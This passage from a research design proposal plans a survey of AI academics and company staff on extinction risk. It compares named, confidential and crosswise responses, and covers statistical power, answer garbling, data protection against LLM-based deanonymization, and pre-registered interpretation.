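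The centre should let anyone who refuses publication answer in confidence. If it dropped them instead, it could not tell whether the rest had changed their answers or worried people had left. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in the confidential group agree with the 10% statement. In the named group, 70 of every 100 accept publication and 21 of them agree, while 30 refuse and 15 of those agree in confidence. The website would show 30% agreement, although 36% of the whole named group agree. Of the ten-point gap between 40% and 30%, four points come from people changing their answers and six from people refusing publication.

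Offering a confidential alternative will probably make more people refuse. That is acceptable, because researchers can usually decline to comment in real life too. Refusing also wouldn't expose anyone, since a person whose name is missing from the website could have been in another group or never replied.

### Predictions, placebos and attention checks

After giving their own answers, respondents would guess what percentage of academics, and of company staff, agree with the 10% statement in confidence, and what percentage would agree under their own names. Comparing these guesses with the actual answers would show whether academics underestimate how worried other academics are. Respondents might also expect agreement to fall by 20 points when answers are published with names, when it actually falls by only four. In that case, some of them would be staying quiet for fear of a penalty that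 hardly exists, and telling them about the result might help.

Two placebo statements would help to detect errors. The first is "I have served a prison sentence for faking research data", which is sensitive but true of almost nobody. The team could use it to estimate how many people answered the crosswise questions carelessly, and then correct the other results. Atsusaka and Stevenson advise choosing a placebo on the same topic as the main question, but more people might treat such a statement, such as one about extinction this week, as a joke.

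The second placebo is the harmless statement about people landing on Mars by 2040. If the named and confidential groups answered it differently, the most likely explanation would be that different kinds of people had stayed in each.

Attention checks, such as the question about a picture of an aeroplane, should come before the centre assigns people to groups. More people will probably lose patience with the crosswise instructions than with a direct question, so removing careless respondents afterwards could leave the groups no longer comparable. The order of "same" and "different" should also vary at random, because careless people tend to choose the first option.

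None of this deals with non-response. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The centre could offer a random half of the academics $200. If many more of them replied than in the other half, and the two halves gave about the same answers, there would be less reason to worry that people who never reply hold different views.

### How many people the survey needs

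Suppose first that everyone answers the same question and 40% agree. With 300 company staff, the 95% margin of error is under 6 percentage points for a direct question and about 11 for a crosswise question. For a list experiment, it is about 23 points if the counts have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate of 40% would be compatible with a true share from about 17% to 63%. With the average variances that Blair and colleagues found, the list experiment's margin is about 21 points.

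Dividing respondents among three groups makes this problem worse. The next table assumes equal groups, 40% agreement, birthday months that cover a quarter of the year and no careless answers. The middle column uses roughly the sample size one might hope for from a survey of every frontier AI company, since 1,171 employees signed the July letter and 1,334 answered Anthropic's survey of its own staff.

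| Quantity, in percentage points | 2,778 academics | 1,200 staff of several companies | 300 staff of one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the confidential group | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Margin for the crosswise group | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Margin for the gap between named and confidential | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Margin for the gap between confidential and crosswise | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Smallest named–confidential gap with an 80% chance of detection | 6 | 10 | 19 |
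| Smallest confidential–crosswise gap with an 80% chance of detection | 10 | 16 | 31 |

Each figure in the last two rows is 2.8 times the standard error of the gap. For the gap between academics' confidential and crosswise answers, the standard error is √(0.24/926 + 0.99/926) = 0.036, or 3.6 points, and 2.8 times that is about 10 points.

With 2,778 academics, the survey could detect a moderate effect of publication but only a large gap between confidential answers and beliefs. The smallest gap the crosswise method could detect would be 10 points, or 12 after correcting for 15% careless answers. Most of the sensitivity biases that Blair and colleagues measured were smaller than that. Even if no answers were careless, detecting a five-point gap would take about 11,600 respondents, more than half the number of authors AI Impacts tried to reach in 2023.

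Splitting the academics equally among the three groups seems better than putting half in the crosswise group and a quarter in each of the others, because the comparison between named and confidential answers is easier to interpret. The unequal split would reduce the margin for the crosswise gap from 7.1 to 6.4 points, but raise the margin for the publication gap from 4.5 to 5.2.

A single laboratory should not use all three versions. With 300 respondents, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect of publication only if publication changed the answers of about one person in five. Leaving out the crosswise group would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 19 to 16 percentage points, which is still large. The crosswise model would also be imprecise at a small laboratory, even if everyone replied. With all 100 employees answering, the birthdays alone would add a margin of error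 of 17 points, whereas honest answers to a direct question would give an exact result.

The team should treat staff from all the companies as one group and not rank companies by how candid their employees are. Even comparing academics with company staff is difficult, because the effect of publication on the two groups would have to differ by about 12 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

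### Staff who don't trust the birthdays

An engineer who understands probability will notice that one crosswise answer is safer than the other. If 40% of staff agree with the 10% statement, answering "different" raises the probability that she agrees to 67%, while answering "same" lowers it to 18%. If she fears a leak, she can answer "same" whatever she believes. If a quarter of the worried staff did this, the crosswise estimate would fall from 40% to 25%, and staff who gave honest confidential answers would appear to have exaggerated their worry.

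Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, studied this problem in theory and in the laboratory. In theory, randomised response works no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation, because they can ignore the chance device and give the safest answer. It worked much better than predicted in the experiments, but participants' behaviour moved towards the prediction when they could learn from one another's results. Colleagues at an AI company who discussed the survey might learn in the same way.

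An alternative, which Chassang and Zehnder call hard garbling, is to have a computer change a random share of the recorded answers. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this in telephone surveys of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. When asked directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment by their supervisors. When workers knew that the computer would record some answers as complaints regardless of what was said, the estimated rate was almost four times as high. Nobody knows the true rate, but the result suggests that people can be more willing to speak when a recorded complaint could have come from the computer.

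For AI staff, the survey software could record "agree" for a random fifth of respondents, whatever they chose. If 52% of the recorded answers were "agree", the estimated share who chose "agree" would be (0.52 − 0.20)/0.80 = 40%. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 10 for a crosswise question. But this would protect only people who were afraid to seem worried, because every recorded "disagree" would be genuine. To protect unworried staff as well, the software would have to change answers in both directions, which adds more noise. Respondents would also have to believe that the software changes answers.

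The team should test the method on some of the company staff before the main survey. A planned follow-up in Bangladesh, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, will compare high and low rates of switching, and its results could help the team choose a rate.

### Keeping the answers safe

The survey centre should store names and payments in one file and answers in another, and keep no link between them except for people who agreed to publication. Keeping no link is the surest way to prevent a hacker or a court from matching names to answers. The centre can still record who has finished, so that it can pay them and stop sending reminders, without recording which answers are theirs.

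Removing names is no longer enough to make written answers anonymous. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, including 125 with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI agent that named 11 of 33 scientists, apparently correctly in nine cases. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and produced 72 named candidates for further checking. None of these studies had a list of true identities, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the danger is clear enough that the survey should not ask for written comments from people it has promised confidentiality.

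Results for small teams can reveal individual answers. If all eight members of a safety team disagree with the 10% statement, publishing "0%" reveals what each of them said. Publishing one figure for the whole company and another for the company without that team reveals almost as much, because readers can work out the difference. The centre should publish no figure for fewer than 50 people and should not ask which team anyone belongs to. These rules would protect people who answer candidly, though they might not make people more candid. Boudreau and colleagues found that removing details of workers' teams and supervisors did not significantly increase reports of harassment.

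Staff at AI companies can answer a confidential survey at home on their own computers without involving their employer, but a named answer might break company rules on public statements. The team should first ask each company to promise in writing not to punish anyone for taking part. If a company refuses, the centre should not offer its staff the named version. The named results would then come from the more tolerant companies and would probably understate how much publication affects answers across the industry.

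A company's approval of the survey could make staff suspicious. Blair and colleagues report that participants in the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, differ widely in who they think is behind it. AI staff might imagine that their employer paid for the survey or will see the data. The survey should therefore end by asking them who they think could find out their answers. If many name their employer, the confidential answers are less trustworthy.

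The named answers could also harm respondents years later. A future employer might search the website for alarmists, and a campaigner might use it to harass sceptics. Before submitting her answers, each respondent in the named group should see exactly what the website will show and have one more chance to choose confidentiality. The centre should publish only whether she agreed with the two statements, and keep the probability she gave confidential.

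Both sides of a political dispute would search the results for useful numbers. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 other AI researchers supported Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction while the Pentagon rejected it. The team should commit in advance to a publication date and to reporting every comparison, so that nobody can suppress an awkward result. It can do less about respondents who want to influence policy. A researcher who favours regulation might agree with the 10% statement in all three versions even though she thinks the chance is 2%, and comparing the groups would not reveal this.

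### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The survey would produce eight comparisons, covering two gaps, two thresholds and two lists. Even if no real gaps existed, there would be a 34% chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. The team should therefore specify its main test beforehand. The best choice is the gap between named and confidential answers to the 10% statement, tested separately for academics and company staff.

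The percentages below are invented examples of the share of respondents who agree with the 10% statement. The crosswise figures are corrected for careless answers.

| Interpretation | Named | Confidential | Crosswise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers understate the risk in public only | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| They also understate it in confidence | 28% | 40% | 55% |
| They overstate the risk in public only | 52% | 40% | 39% |
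| They also overstate it in confidence | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| No large distortion | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The second pattern could also arise if the correction for careless answers failed. The 1% statement helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that 80% of researchers agree with it when asked in confidence. Careless answers pull every crosswise estimate towards 50%, so they would raise the figure for the 10% statement and lower the one for the 1% statement. If researchers were hiding their worry, both figures should rise.

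The fourth pattern would be hard to interpret among company staff, because worried people who always choose the safer crosswise answer would also lower both figures. If hard garbling gave close to 40% in the same companies, self-protection would be the better explanation. If it also gave about 25%, the staff were probably overstating their worry.

The team should report "no large distortion" only if the whole 95% interval for a gap lies within ten points of zero. A statistically insignificant gap is not enough to show that researchers are candid, because a small survey could miss a large distortion. With 2,778 academics, the survey would meet this standard for both gaps if publication changed measured agreement by no more than about 5 points and the corrected crosswise figure was within 2 points of the confidential one. With 1,200 company staff, it could meet the standard for publication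 but not for the crosswise gap, where the margin of error alone is 11 points. With 300 staff and agreement near 40%, it could not meet the standard for either gap.
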